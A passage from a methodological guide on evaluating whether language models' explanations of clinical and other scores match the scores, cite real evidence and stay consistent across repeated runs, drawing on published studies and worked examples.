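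For anxiety scores, a more useful question is whether the explanation justifies the given score, a clearly higher one or a clearly lower one, with another option for explanations too vague to judge. A plain "no" would not show whether the explanation fits a higher or a lower score.

### Estimating the score from the explanation

Raters who estimate scores need a description of the scale along with the explanation. For example, a rater estimating the scores behind five explanations from the anxiety study would need a description of the scale used there.

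| Model's score | Rater's estimate | Error | Size of error if the guess is always 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | +1 | 5 |
| 8 | 7 | -1 | 1 |
| 12 | 9 | -3 | 3 |
| 15 | 10 | -5 | 6 |
| 6 | 7 | +1 | 3 |

If s is the model's score and r is the rater's estimate, the mean absolute error is the average of |r − s|. Here it is (1 + 1 + 3 + 5 + 1) / 5 = 2.2 points. Someone who always guessed 9, the mean of the model's five scores, without reading the explanations would be off by 3.6 points on average. Always guessing the median, 8, would reduce that slightly to 3.4. The explanations therefore contain some information about the scores, since the rater's error is more than a third lower than with either guess.

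The mean signed error, the average of r − s, is (1 − 1 − 3 − 5 + 1) / 5 = -1.4, so the estimates are too low overall. This comes mainly from the scores of 12 and 15, whose explanations describe milder anxiety than the scores indicate. Raters often avoid the ends of a scale, which could produce a similar pattern, but the rater overestimated the 4 by only one point, even though it is almost as far from the average score as the 15 is.

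A correlation would hide this problem, because it ignores whether the estimates are too low or too close together. Here it is about 0.98, yet the model put two of these speakers in the clinical range, and someone who read only the explanations would put nobody there. How often the estimate falls in the same range as the score is also worth reporting, and here it does so only two times out of five. One of the three mismatches is the 8 that the rater estimated as 7. Since this measure counts even a small error near a boundary as a mismatch, it should accompany the mean absolute error.

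In fact checking, it can be difficult to infer a verdict from its explanation. *Generating Fact Checking Explanations* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) used claims from PolitiFact, a website that gives each claim one of six verdicts from "true" to "pants on fire". The dataset leaves out any sentence of the explanation that contains the verdict or similar words. When annotators tried to infer the verdict, their agreement was only 0.20 for the explanations that human fact checkers had written, and 0.23 and 0.33 for two sets that models had assembled from sentences in the fact checkers' reports.

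These figures may understate how well the annotators did, because Fleiss' kappa, the measure of agreement, counts a disagreement between "true" and "mostly true" as heavily as one between "true" and "pants on fire". But a small language model trained on the human explanations also had trouble with the task, scoring 0.443 out of 1 for accuracy averaged over the six verdicts. Part of the difficulty therefore probably lies in the explanations, which may not contain enough information to separate neighbouring verdicts once the telltale words are removed.

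Annotators can also agree with each other without recovering the verdict. *Towards Explainable Fact Checking* (2021), which reprints the study, separates the cases where annotators agreed on the right verdict, agreed on a wrong one, or agreed that there was too little information. Evaluators of numerical scores should do the same, because two raters who both estimate 5 from the explanation of a score of 15 agree perfectly but are both wrong.

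Giving annotators fewer options did not solve the problem. In *Generating Fluent Fact Checking Explanations with Unsupervised Post-Editing* (2021), annotators chose between "true", "false" and "insufficient". For PolitiFact claims, two annotators each judged 30 explanations made of extracted sentences and 30 that a program had edited and paraphrased. On the extracted sentences, one annotator matched the original verdict 20 times and the other only 11.

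The reported success rates for the extracted sentences, 80% and 44%, exclude explanations that an annotator called insufficient. Including them lowers the rates to 67% and 37%. Across both kinds of explanation, the annotators recovered the verdict in 58 of 120 judgements and found the explanation insufficient in 26. For a second set of claims, about health, they recovered the verdict in 69 of 120 judgements and never chose "insufficient". Guessing "true" or "false" at random would have matched about 60 in each set. If raters are allowed to say that they cannot tell, the evaluator should count those answers in the total, because an explanation that conveys no score has failed the test.

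A detailed scoring guide, or rubric, may help. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers judged how complete models' answers to questions about an article were. They chose one of four labels (complete, missing minor information, missing major information or missing everything) and explained their choice. Three experts turned 145 of these explained judgements into scores from 0 to 100. Their rubric took off 5 to 30 points for missing minor details, at least 40 for a missing major part, and more than 50 if the answer gave less than half of the correct information.

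| Judgements | Number | Agreement between pairs of experts on the order | Average difference between pairs, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 145 | 0.78 to 0.82 | 7 to 10 |
| Missing minor information | 52 | 0.51 to 0.62 | 4 to 6 |
| Missing major information | 53 | 0.16 to 0.25 | 13 to 22 |

Rank correlation measures agreement on the order, where 1 means that two experts put the judgements in the same order and 0 means that their orders are unrelated. The overall figures look excellent, but the experts could see the original labels, so the test was not strictly score-blind. The labels alone account for most of the agreement. When Wadhwa and colleagues replaced the four labels with 100, 70, 30 and 0, without using the explanations, the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.85 with the experts' average scores.

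The rows for a single label are more informative, because within them only the explanation and a list of missing sentences could guide the experts. The experts agreed fairly well on how serious minor omissions were but poorly on major ones. Raters in the PTSD study by Kaliosis and colleagues also found fine judgements of severity difficult, agreeing little better than chance on individual claims. If trained people with a rubric can differ by 20 points out of 100, evaluators should not expect a rater to distinguish a 14 from a 16 on the anxiety scale.

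GPT-4 did the same task with and without the rubric, which provides evidence that the rubric itself helps. Its scores differed from the experts' by an average of 8.1 points with the rubric and 12.9 without. For judgements of minor omissions, the rubric raised the rank correlation from 0.05 to 0.45. The experts did not do the task both ways, but people probably benefit as well, since without a rubric each rater has to decide what a 9 means. For the anxiety scale, a rubric could describe the usual frequency, distress and effect on daily life at several scores, with a short example of each.

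### Where each design can go wrong

Raters who can see the score may look for reasons to accept it and overlook reasons to doubt it. Kim and colleagues gave raters an extra option for scores too far off for them to judge how informative the explanation was, and nobody ever chose it. The scores may simply have been reasonable, since each was an average of several people's judgements, but raters who defer to the printed score would also leave that option unused.

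The instructions should therefore say that some scores are wrong, and the sample should include planted mismatches so that this is true. Reconstruction avoids the problem entirely, but if the same people then rate the match, they may defend their own estimates and reject a score they would otherwise have accepted. With enough raters, it is better to have one group estimate the scores and another rate the match.

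**A vague explanation fits many scores.** "The speaker shows signs of anxiety that may affect daily life" could accompany anything from an 8 to a 15, and a rater who sees it beside a 9 has no reason to object. The evaluator can detect this by pairing the same explanations with scores five points too high or too low and showing them to other raters. Suppose raters accept 90% of the explanations with their real scores. If they accept only 30% with the altered scores, the explanations are specific. If they accept 75%, either the explanations are vague or the raters are not paying attention. Planted mismatches with very specific explanations, such as the example record with a score of 17, help to show which is the case.

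A vague explanation can also pass the reconstruction test if the evaluator averages the raters' estimates before calculating the error. Suppose three raters read a vague explanation of a score of 9 and estimate 4, 9 and 14. Their average matches the score exactly, although two of them were wrong by five points. The evaluator should calculate each rater's absolute error first and then average the errors, which gives 3.3 points.

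Raters can also give the lowest and highest scores that the explanation would justify. The score matches if it falls within that range, and a narrower range means the explanation is more specific. A score of 9 is a much better result when the range is 8 to 10 than when it is 3 to 17.

**An explanation can pass as matching its score just by repeating it.** FLEUR's explanations often repeated the score. One said that a caption "does not accurately describe the image" and ended with "Therefore, the score is 0.7284017205238342." The number matches the score, but the criticism hardly suits a score so far above the middle of the scale. A rater who compares only the numbers would miss this mismatch, and a rater in a reconstruction test would just copy the number.

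People do not always accept explanations that only repeat the score. FLAN-T5 sometimes gave nothing but its rating as the explanation. Crowdworkers accepted only 24% of its explanations, though Zhan and colleagues do not say how many only repeated the rating. In a direct rating, it should help to tell raters that a repeated score does not count as a reason and to show them examples. Chen and colleagues trained their workers to recognise vacuous explanations.

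For reconstruction, the evaluator has to remove the score words, including the number itself, the names of the score ranges and general verdicts such as "mild" or "severe". Numbers that are part of the evidence, such as "three nights last week", should stay. In the example record, the evaluator would delete "so the anxiety is mild rather than severe" and keep the rest. Raters would still read that the worry, poor sleep and tight chest go beyond ordinary concern, and that the trouble does not come every night.

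Both versions are worth testing, with different raters for each. The full version shows what score a user would take from the explanation, and the shortened one shows what score the reasons suggest by themselves. If raters estimate 9 from the full version and 13 from the shortened one, the lower estimate comes mostly from the word "mild", and the reasons point to a more serious problem.

Removing words can also damage an explanation. Jiang and colleagues warn that the parts of ordinary prose that reveal an answer are hard to separate from the parts that justify it, and that simply masking the revealing words does not work for automatic measures. A human editor can do better by rewriting the sentence so that it reads naturally. A second person should check that the new version keeps all the evidence and does not hint at the score.

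### Automatic measures of label consistency

Human reconstruction is slow, so researchers have built automatic versions in which a second model takes the place of the rater. These measures usually deal with labels, such as "true" and "false", instead of numerical scores. If x is the input, z the explanation and y the label that the first model chose, the measure is

consistency = accuracy in predicting y from x and z − accuracy in predicting y from x alone.

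Like the comparison with always guessing 9, the subtraction removes what the second model could have predicted without the explanation.

Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, proposed three axioms that any such measure should satisfy:

- **The label itself gets the highest score.** Nothing is more consistent with the label "true" than the word "true", so a measure should rate the bare label above every other explanation.
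- **The measure responds to meaning.** Its result should stay the same when the wording changes but the meaning does not, and should change when the meaning does.
- **The first model's accuracy makes no difference.** The bare label identifies a wrong answer as clearly as a right one, so it should get about the same result in both cases.

None of the existing measures that Chan and colleagues tested satisfied all three axioms. In one dataset, where the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the bare label should have made the first model's choice obvious, but it scored -1.7 points on one existing measure and only 9.1 on another. The second models in these measures had already learned a lot from other text, which made it hard to isolate what the explanation contributed. On a new measure whose second models started with no such knowledge, the bare label scored 54.8 points.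 The new measure also did best on the third axiom, but an existing measure responded better to changes of meaning in two of the three datasets.

Chan and colleagues tried the first axiom on people by asking five annotators to predict a model's answers to 50 multiple-choice questions. People can't unlearn their language, so in one condition the researchers replaced every letter with the next one in the alphabet, which turned "hello" into "ifmmp". The annotators then had to learn the patterns from a few examples. Seeing the bare label raised their accuracy by 72 points with the coded text and 52 points with ordinary text. The gain was probably smaller with ordinary text because people could often guess the answer from the question, which leaves an explanation less room to help.

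The first axiom also shows the main weakness of consistency as a standard, because an explanation that only states the label gets the highest possible result but explains nothing. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that consistency alone cannot capture plausibility or process faithfulness. An evaluator who reports a small reconstruction error should therefore also report how informative the explanations were, or how large the error was after removing the score words.

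The axioms also suggest some checks for human raters. A few items can contain only the score, and a rater who fails to copy it has misunderstood the form. Others can reword an explanation without changing its meaning, and the estimates should stay about the same. But if "not every night" becomes "every night", the estimates should rise. Chan and colleagues apply the third axiom only to the bare label, because a real explanation may well be worse when the answer is wrong. If reconstruction errors are larger for anxiety scores that disagree with the questionnaire, the raters are therefore not necessarily at fault, and the explanations of those scores are worth checking.

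## Do the keywords support the explanation?

A rater who checks a keyword must decide whether it occurs in the source, whether it means there what the explanation says, whether it bears on the claim, and whether the model has left out evidence against the claim. A text search can settle only the first of these. The table shows the other three checks on invented examples of keywords for the anxiety record.

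| Keyword | Claim in the explanation | Occurs in the account | Has the stated meaning | Bears on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "slept badly" | The speaker sleeps poorly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "social withdrawal" | The speaker avoids other people | No | | |
| "worried about money" | The speaker worries about money | Yes | No | |
| "ring my sister" | The speaker worries about family | Yes | Yes | No |

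Missing evidence has no column because it is a fault of the whole list, not of any one keyword.

### Does the keyword occur in the source?

An exact search looks for the keyword character by character. The program should ignore capitals, punctuation and the difference between straight and curly apostrophes, or it may wrongly reject "can't switch off". It will accept "worried" as a keyword for the example record, because the speaker says "I'm not worried about money".

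A fuzzy search also accepts near matches, which helps when a model changes the ending of a word. One common measure counts the characters that must be added, removed or replaced to turn one phrase into the other, and divides by the length of the longer phrase. Changing "slept badly" to "sleep badly" takes two changes in 11 characters, so the phrases are 82% similar. Changing "I'm not worried about money" to "I'm worried about money" takes four changes in 27 characters, so those are 85% similar. An exact search would reject both changes, but any fuzzy cut-off that accepts the harmless one also accepts the one that reverses the meaning.

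Clinical labels cause the opposite problem. Both searches reject "social withdrawal", correctly for the example record, since the speaker never says it and rings a sister after lunch. But they would also reject it for a speaker who said "I've stopped seeing my friends", which the label summarizes fairly. It is better to have the model quote the speaker's words next to any label, so that the search can find them and the rater can judge whether they support the label.

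Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and Luz (2026), in *Predicting Psychological Well-Being from Spontaneous Speech using LLMs*, used a check of this kind to clean up keywords. They gave 12 models transcripts of short recordings made by 111 people in Scotland during the COVID-19 lockdown. They asked the models to score six aspects of well-being and to give up to five single-word keywords and some short excerpts for each aspect. Before analysing the keywords, they removed any that did not occur in the transcripts.

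After filtering, one model's most prominent keywords included "manage", "family", "social" and "positive", which Loweimi and colleagues link to aspects of well-being such as good relations with others. Filtering can't justify that reading, because "family" could also come from "I haven't seen my family since March". Three of the four words also appear in the prompt's descriptions of well-being, so the prompt may have led the model to select them. Evaluators who filter keywords should report how many they removed, since a cleaned list makes the model look more reliable than it was.

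A keyword can also match the transcript but misrepresent the speaker's answer. Kaliosis and colleagues note that some of their participants read the interview questions aloud, so those transcripts include the questions. One question asked about the three worst things that had happened in the past five years, and a search would find "worst things" in the transcript even if the speaker had answered "nothing much". Speech recognition can also drop a "not", so that the keyword matches a transcript that is itself wrong. Someone should check the keywords against the recording for a sample of the outputs.

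Models usually quote short texts accurately, but can be less accurate with long ones. In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, Elbakian and Carton (2025) asked GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro to label documents and quote the evidence, then measured how often a response contained no exact quotation. On three sets of shorter texts, the rate was at most 5% for either model. On full scientific articles, it was 40% for GPT-4 and 25% for Gemini. Newer models probably do better, but evaluators should still test with texts as long as the ones they will use.

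### Does it mean there what the explanation says?

"Worried about money" fails as support because the word before it negates it. A program could catch many such cases by looking for "not" or "never" near each keyword. It would miss "my sister is worried about money", which is about someone else, and "I used to be worried about money", which is about the past. It would also wrongly flag "can't switch off", which contains a negative but is good evidence of anxiety.

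Elbakian and Carton give an invented example from content moderation. A user writes about "b****'n great barbecue" at a new restaurant, and a model removes the comment. If the model's explanation is that the comment uses a swear word as a personal attack, a moderator who reads only the explanation has no reason to object. The mistake is obvious if the explanation quotes the whole sentence.

Raters should see each keyword highlighted in the full account. Single words are especially easy to misread because they may occur several times with different meanings. If a speaker says "I'm not worried about money" and later "I'm worried about my son", "worried" could come from either statement. Asking the model for a phrase of at least four or five words usually makes clear which passage the keyword comes from.

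### Does it bear on the claim?

A keyword can be accurate without being evidence for the claim. For example, a speaker may mention ringing their sister, but people do that for many reasons, so it is weak evidence that the speaker worries. Raters can ask whether the speaker would be less likely to say the same thing if the claim were false. "I walk in the mornings" fails this test as evidence of anxiety, because it fits a calm speaker as well as an anxious one.

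A keyword can support one claim in an explanation and count against another. "Not every night" is evidence that the speaker's anxiety is mild, but it counts against a claim that the speaker sleeps badly all the time. If a model lists five keywords under an explanation with four claims, raters have to guess which keyword goes with which claim, and a generous rater will usually find one that fits. The prompt should include an instruction to attach each keyword to a claim. Raters can then mark each keyword as supporting its claim, making no difference to it or counting against it.

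Clinicians are most useful for this question. A lay rater might accept a tight chest as evidence of anxiety without considering that it can also be a sign of heart trouble.

### Has the model left out contrary evidence?

In the run that gave the same speaker a 4, the explanation cited five reassuring phrases, including "ring my sister" and "settles me". All five occur in the account, mean what the explanation says and support its claim that the speaker is coping. A rater who checks them one by one will find nothing wrong, but the explanation omits the tight chest, the bad nights and the worry that the speaker can't switch off.

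To find omissions, a rater has to mark the passages that matter in the account before seeing the keywords. For example, a rater might mark four passages that suggest more anxiety and six that suggest less.

| Run | Passages suggesting more anxiety that the model cited | Passages suggesting less anxiety that the model cited |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 9 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 6 |
| Score of 4 | 0 of 4 | 5 of 6 |

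Both lists are one-sided, but a limit of five keywords forces the model to leave something out, and the explanation for the score of 9 mentions the garden. An omission is a fault only if it matters to the conclusion. The form should therefore include the question "Does the account contain anything missing from the explanation that would make the score clearly higher or lower?" If so, the rater should copy out the passage so that others can check it.

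A model can also miss the evidence completely. In one of Elbakian and Carton's examples, GPT-4 had to say whether a scientific abstract supported or contradicted the claim that gene expression hardly varies between genetically identical cells. It answered that the abstract had no relevant information. But the abstract says that such cells "can display markedly different phenotypes" (observable traits). When the researchers showed GPT-4 that sentence alone, it correctly chose "contradict". Checking the cited evidence would not have revealed the error in the first answer, because GPT-4 cited none.

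### The PTSD study

Kaliosis and colleagues asked their raters separate questions about grounding, inference and severity. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, had estimated the severity of each patient's PTSD and explained its estimate. GPT-5 then split the explanations for 50 transcripts into 359 claims, about seven per transcript. The researchers told it to keep the original wording, put one observation or inference in each claim, leave out the score and aim for no more than eight claims.

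Three trained graduate students rated every claim independently. For each one, they saw the claim, the full transcript and the model's score. They first judged whether the patient's words supported the claim, with separate answers for claims the patient had directly mentioned and claims a reader could reasonably infer. They then judged whether the model's inference was correct and, assuming it was, whether the severity assessment was too low, too high or about right.

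| Question | Majority verdict | At least one rater objected | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the patient's words support the claim? | 88.9% directly mentioned, 6.4% inferred, 3.6% unsupported, 1.1% no majority | 9.2% | 0.424 |
| Is the inference correct? | 88.6% correct, 11.4% incorrect | 18.9% | 0.575 |
| Is the severity assessment right? | Dropped after a pilot | | 0.038 |

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement corrected for chance. When nearly every claim is sound, raters will agree most of the time even if they don't read carefully. Alpha takes this into account, which is why the first two values look low even though pairs of raters gave the same answer for 94.8% and 90.9% of claims.

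The results show why grounding and inference need separate questions. The majority judged 41 claims incorrect but only 13 unsupported, and reached no verdict on the support for another four. At least 24 claims were therefore wrong conclusions drawn from something the patient had said or implied. A study that measured only support would have counted these claims as successes.

The study worded its question about inference inconsistently. In the general instructions, it told raters to judge whether the reasoning behind a claim "supports the assessment made", but on the form it asked whether the inference was accurate. These questions can have different answers. For example, "The patient enjoys gardening" may be an accurate inference but do little to justify a PTSD score. Some of the disagreement could come from some raters following the instructions and others following the form.

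Kaliosis and colleagues dropped the severity question because agreement was so low, which they attributed to the difficulty of judging severity claim by claim. The question may also have been impossible to answer for many claims. GPT-5 had removed the scores from the claims, and a statement such as "the emotional tone is generally neutral" doesn't state a severity that raters could call too high or too low. Raters may instead have judged the score for the whole transcript or guessed what the claim implied. Severity is easier to judge for a complete explanation because raters can see all the evidence.

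### Rating whole explanations or single claims

The error rate per claim can be much lower than the share of explanations that contain an error. In the PTSD study, 11.4% of claims were incorrect, and the average explanation had 7.2 claims. If the errors were spread at random, about 58% of explanations (1 − 0.886^7.2) would contain at least one. Errors probably cluster in the harder transcripts, so the true share may be lower, but a nurse would still find errors in far more than one in nine explanations.

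Rating whole explanations is quicker, but *Averaging Bias* found that raters may let a serious error pass if the rest is sound. An overall rating of 3 out of 5 also doesn't show which sentence was wrong. Rating each claim separately locates the error, which helps whoever has to fix the prompt.

One drawback of splitting is that it treats every claim as equally important, so an explanation with six trivial truths and one false claim about suicidal thoughts would be 86% correct. Splitting can also break up an argument. In the example record, the explanation is that the trouble does not come every night and the garden brings relief, "so the anxiety is mild rather than severe". No passage in the account directly supports that conclusion, so raters can judge it only if they also see the two observations it rests on.

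The person or program doing the splitting can make mistakes too. One example in GPT-5's instructions presents this as a single claim: the patient shows no clear signs of PTSD but reports trouble with memory and concentration, which might be connected to it. That is at least two statements, and a rater could accept one and reject the other. The advice to stop at eight claims may have led to more statements being combined this way, since the average number of claims was already above seven.

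A sensible compromise is to have raters judge individual claims for grounding, meaning and relevance, with the full explanation visible, and then say whether the explanation as a whole left out anything important. None of the three questions in the PTSD study covered omissions, and raters can't detect them by judging claims separately.

### Writing the keywords first

Most prompts ask for keywords after the score or the explanation, so the model may simply pick words that fit what it has already written. In *COKE*, Joshi, Venkatapathy and colleagues put the keywords first, in a method they call Chain-of-Keywords. They used it to predict the ratings from 1 to 5 that people gave to aspects of short stories, such as the ending or the characters.

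The method uses two small models. The first reads the story and writes a list of keywords, followed by an explanation. The second predicts a rating from the story and the keywords, without the explanation. The first model writes up to 100 different lists for the same story, and the method averages the resulting ratings. To train the models, Joshi and colleagues extracted keywords from explanations people had written and removed words that expressed a feeling, such as "boring".

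They did this because free-text explanations seemed to bias the rating. In the training data, favourable explanations used "I" about twice as often as unfavourable ones, as in "I love". A model that starts an explanation with "I" is therefore more likely to continue with praise, whatever the story is like, and the praise leads to a high rating. The table compares different inputs to the rating model, with ten samples per story when the input included keywords or explanations.

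| Input to the rating model | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Story | 0.272 |
| Story and explanation | 0.204 |
| Explanation without the story | 0.191 |
| Story and keywords | 0.273 |
| Story and keywords, with an explanation written afterwards | 0.280 |

Adding an explanation made the ratings worse, and removing the story as well made little further difference. The rating model apparently relied on the explanation and largely ignored the story. Keywords did not make the ratings worse, but with ten samples they were hardly better than the story alone. A larger keyword model and 100 samples raised the correlation to 0.314. This is slightly above the 0.304 for one human rater predicting another, a low figure that also shows how much people disagree about stories.

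Ratings based on keywords also varied more from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of 0.51, compared with 0.34 for ratings based on the story and an explanation. Joshi and colleagues give these figures for a scale from 0 to 1, but the true scale may be different, because 0.51 on that scale would mean that almost every rating was at one end or the other. They treat variety as an advantage because they want to imitate the range of opinion among readers. It would be a drawback for an anxiety score, since the same account should not produce a 4 on one run and a 15 on the next.

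The benefit of asking for keywords first came from models that Joshi and colleagues had trained for the task, so the results do not mean that evaluators can improve an ordinary model this way. When they only prompted Mistral 7B, a small general-purpose model, its correlation was 0.03 with keywords and 0.06 with explanations, both close to useless. In the PTSD study, however, asking Llama 3.1 70B to refer to relevant excerpts slightly raised the correlation with patients' own scores, from 0.443 to 0.467.

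Keywords generated before the explanation still need checking. Chain-of-Keywords doesn't require them to occur in the story, and one list included "naive cliche", which is an opinion. The explanation will also tend to mention the keywords because they are already in the model's context, so raters may find that the two fit together well even when the keywords are bad.

### Comparing the model's reasons with people's reasons

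Some researchers collect evidence from people and measure how closely the model's evidence resembles it, instead of asking raters to judge the model's evidence directly. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*, did this with single words. People marked the words that made a film review positive or negative, and four models did the same. At first the models returned about 80% of the words in each review, while people marked about 30%. A list that long would include most of the words people marked, so the researchers told the models how many words they could choose.

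With that limit, chance-corrected agreement between the words chosen by the models and by people on English reviews was between 0.53 and 0.60 for three of the models and about 0.33 for the fourth. On news articles about forced labour, it ranged from 0.06 to 0.44, depending on the model and the type of abuse. Agreement therefore depends heavily on the task. It also has little to do with what influenced the model, since masking the words people chose affected its predictions about as much as masking the words it chose itself.

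*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares models' complete reasons with those of experts. The experts had chosen the better of two answers to a request and explained why. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points and dropped vague ones, and the researchers kept cases with three to seven points. Each model being tested then chose an answer and listed five reasons, which another model matched to the expert's points. Each reason could match only one point, so a single broad statement could not count several times.

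The score for each case is S / n, where S is the total value of the best set of matches, each worth between 0 and 1, and n is the number of points the expert made. Rationale consistency is the average score over all cases. In one case, the request was to write short advertisements for a game called Tips, and the expert made four points. OpenAI's o3 matched three of them, including that one answer never mentioned the game's name, and scored 75%. The smaller o3-mini chose the same answer as o3 and the expert but matched none of the points, so it scored 0%.

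The best of the 19 models averaged only about 40%. This score is hard to interpret without knowing how many of one expert's points a second expert would make. The limit of five reasons also means a model can't score above 71% when the expert made seven points. The comparison between models is more informative, because o3-mini chose the right answer about as often as o3 but had almost 50% lower rationale consistency.

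Wang and colleagues also found that rewarding a model only for choosing the right answer made its reasons worse. The share of reasons in which the model praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. When the reward also depended on matching the experts' points, that share fell to almost zero.

Another approach is to measure how similar two texts are overall. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* does this with the reasons that seven models and one certified examiner gave for their scores on 30 emails by students of Chinese. A program turned each set of reasons into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar content have similar embeddings. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction.

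The study's figures do not support its conclusion that reasons were more alike when the model and the examiner gave the same score. For six of the seven models, average similarity was higher when the scores differed by one point than when they were equal. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, it was 0.62 against 0.57. The samples are too small to show the opposite, since most of these averages come from 10 to 19 emails and one comes from a single email.

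A more basic problem is that the program removed common words before comparing the texts, using a standard list that includes "not". This makes "errors obscure meaning" and "errors do not obscure meaning" identical, although they differ by about two points out of six in the scoring guide. Embeddings of complete sentences would preserve more of the meaning, but two texts on the same topic can still have very similar embeddings when they disagree about the student's work.

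*T-FIX* (Havaldar, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compares explanations with a list of what experts in a field consider important, rather than with individual people's reasons. It covers seven tasks, including classifying exploding stars and predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each task, a model searched the literature and drafted a list of criteria, and one expert corrected it. GPT-4o then split each explanation into claims and removed those that were unsupported or irrelevant, which left 72% of them. It gave each remaining claim 1 point for fully matching a criterion, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for no match. Removed claims also got 0.

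Suppose a model's rationale for rating a patient at risk of sepsis is that he is 37, has high glucose, has low blood pressure and looks distressed. Low blood pressure is an important sign and gets 1 point. Age matters too, but mainly above 65, so that claim gets 0.5. If the other two match nothing on the list, the explanation scores 1.5 / 4, or 0.375. Adding another true observation that is not on the list would reduce the score to 0.3.

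The final figure does not show whether a claim lost points because the model made it up or because experts rarely use that kind of evidence. These are very different faults, so evaluators should report them separately. Havaldar and colleagues also found that, overall, these scores were only weakly related to whether the models' predictions were right. They acknowledge that one expert per task is too few. Another expert might have written a different list.

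All these comparisons measure resemblance, not support. In the advertisement example, o3-mini's output included the statement that its preferred answer clearly labelled each option. Anyone could confirm this in the text, but it scored nothing because the expert had not mentioned it. Clear labelling may be a weak reason to prefer an advertisement, but a comparison with the expert's list does not show whether it is relevant.

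A model's reason can also resemble a person's without having any support in what the speaker said. Suppose a clinician explains the anxiety score of 9 by saying that people who live alone often worry in the evenings, and the model gives the same reason, but the speaker never mentions living alone. The model would score well on resemblance because it made the same assumption as the clinician.

Human reasons are most useful for finding what the model's explanation left out. Two or three clinicians can read the account independently and list the passages they would rely on. If all of them list the tight chest and the model's explanation omits it, a rater should decide whether including it would change the score. If the explanation cites a passage that none of them listed, the rater should check the account to see whether that passage supports the model's claim.

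## Do repeated runs agree?

The example account received a 9 on one run and a 4 on another, each with an explanation that matched the score. Evaluators can find such inconsistencies only by running the model on the same account several times and comparing the results.

### Exact repeats, reworded prompts and different models

Repetition can mean running the same prompt again, rewording it, or giving it to another model. Disagreement means something different in each case.

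| Type of repetition | What stays the same | What disagreement shows |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repeat | Account, prompt, model and settings | The output depends on chance |
| Reworded prompt | Account, model, settings and the meaning of the request | The output depends on phrasing |
| Different model | Account and prompt | The output depends on the choice of model |

Repeated runs of the same prompt differ because a model usually picks each word at random from the likely candidates. The temperature setting controls how often it picks a less likely one. At a temperature of zero it should always pick the most likely word, but outputs from online services can still vary, so evaluators should repeat runs even at zero. They should also use the settings that real users will have, which is why Loweimi and colleagues kept a typical temperature of about 0.7 in their anxiety study.

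A reworded prompt tests consistency only if it asks for the same thing as the original. Lin (2026), in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, had 11 open models estimate depression from 189 interviews, using many combinations of instructions and answer formats. Telling the models to count only symptoms the participant had explicitly reported typically lowered the share of participants who reached the screening threshold by 27 percentage points. That instruction changes the rules of the assessment, so the lower scores are not a sign of instability. Asking the model to rate as an experienced psychiatrist changed only about 7% of decisions.

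Lin also reversed the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all". Although this should make no difference, the share above the threshold typically moved by 21 points, and by 85 in the worst case. Running one of the models from a compressed file with a different program typically changed 21% of decisions. Evaluators need to record the exact version and settings, or they may mistake a new installation for an exact repeat.

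### A form for comparing two runs

Human raters can sort each pair of runs into one of four categories. In the table, the first run gave the example account a 9 because of evening worry about a son, poor sleep and a tight chest, with some relief from the garden. The second runs are invented.

| Category | Second run |
|---|---|
| Same score, same reasons | 9. The speaker frets about a son at night, sleeps badly and feels tightness in the chest, but gardening helps. |
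| Same score, different but compatible reasons | 9. The speaker can't switch off after the news, but walks every morning and keeps in touch with a sister. |
| Same score, conflicting reasons | 9. The speaker sleeps well and feels calm about the family, but worries about money. |
| Different scores | 4. The speaker has a daily routine, contact with family and a worry with an understandable cause. |

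Two runs can give different reasons that are both true, but if the reasons conflict, at least one explanation must be wrong. A rater can see this without reading the account. Someone should then check both explanations against the account to find the error.

Compatible reasons are harder to interpret. A two-sentence explanation has to leave things out, so two runs may pick different parts of the same evidence. But a nurse who reads only the second run in the table would not learn about the son. These pairs are therefore worth counting separately from full agreement.

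A program can compare the scores once the evaluator has decided how close two scores must be to count as the same. On a 22-point scale, it seems reasonable to allow a difference of one point and to report separately any pair that falls in different clinical ranges, such as a 7 and an 8. The raters should judge the reasons before seeing the scores, because equal scores could make the reasons look more alike than they are.

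When the scores differ, the rater also says whether the two runs contradict each other about the facts, rely on different facts, or weigh the same facts differently. The runs that gave the 9 and the 4 rely mostly on different facts, since the second leaves out the tight chest and the bad nights. A prompt that asks for evidence on both sides might fix that. If the runs had weighed the same facts differently, a more detailed scoring guide would be the better fix.

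Three runs of an account make three pairs and five runs make ten, but raters don't need to compare them all. Comparing two randomly chosen runs from each account is enough to estimate how often a pair agrees, and it leaves time for more accounts. Planting a few pairs with known answers is useful here too. Raters should put an explanation and a careful paraphrase of it in the first category, and an explanation and a copy with one fact reversed in the third.

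### How medical studies rate repeated answers

In several medical studies, experts compared a chatbot's repeated answers. The answers gave medical advice rather than explanations of scores, but the results show how much measured consistency depends on how it is defined.

In *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility*, Gandini, Lindskog and colleagues (2026) asked five chatbots nine questions about bone stress injuries. Three people asked each question from separate devices. Two reviewers then rated the similarity of the three answers from 1 to 3, where 1 meant substantial differences in meaning or information, 2 minor variations in phrasing or emphasis, and 3 nearly identical content and interpretation.

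ChatGPT had the highest average, 2.56, followed by Perplexity and Gemini with 2.22, Claude with 2.17 and Copilot with 1.89. The two reviewers agreed almost perfectly, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.95. But each average comes from only 18 ratings, so the gap between Gemini and Claude is one point on one rating. The scale also has no level for answers that give different but compatible advice, so a reviewer has to call them either a minor variation or a substantial difference.

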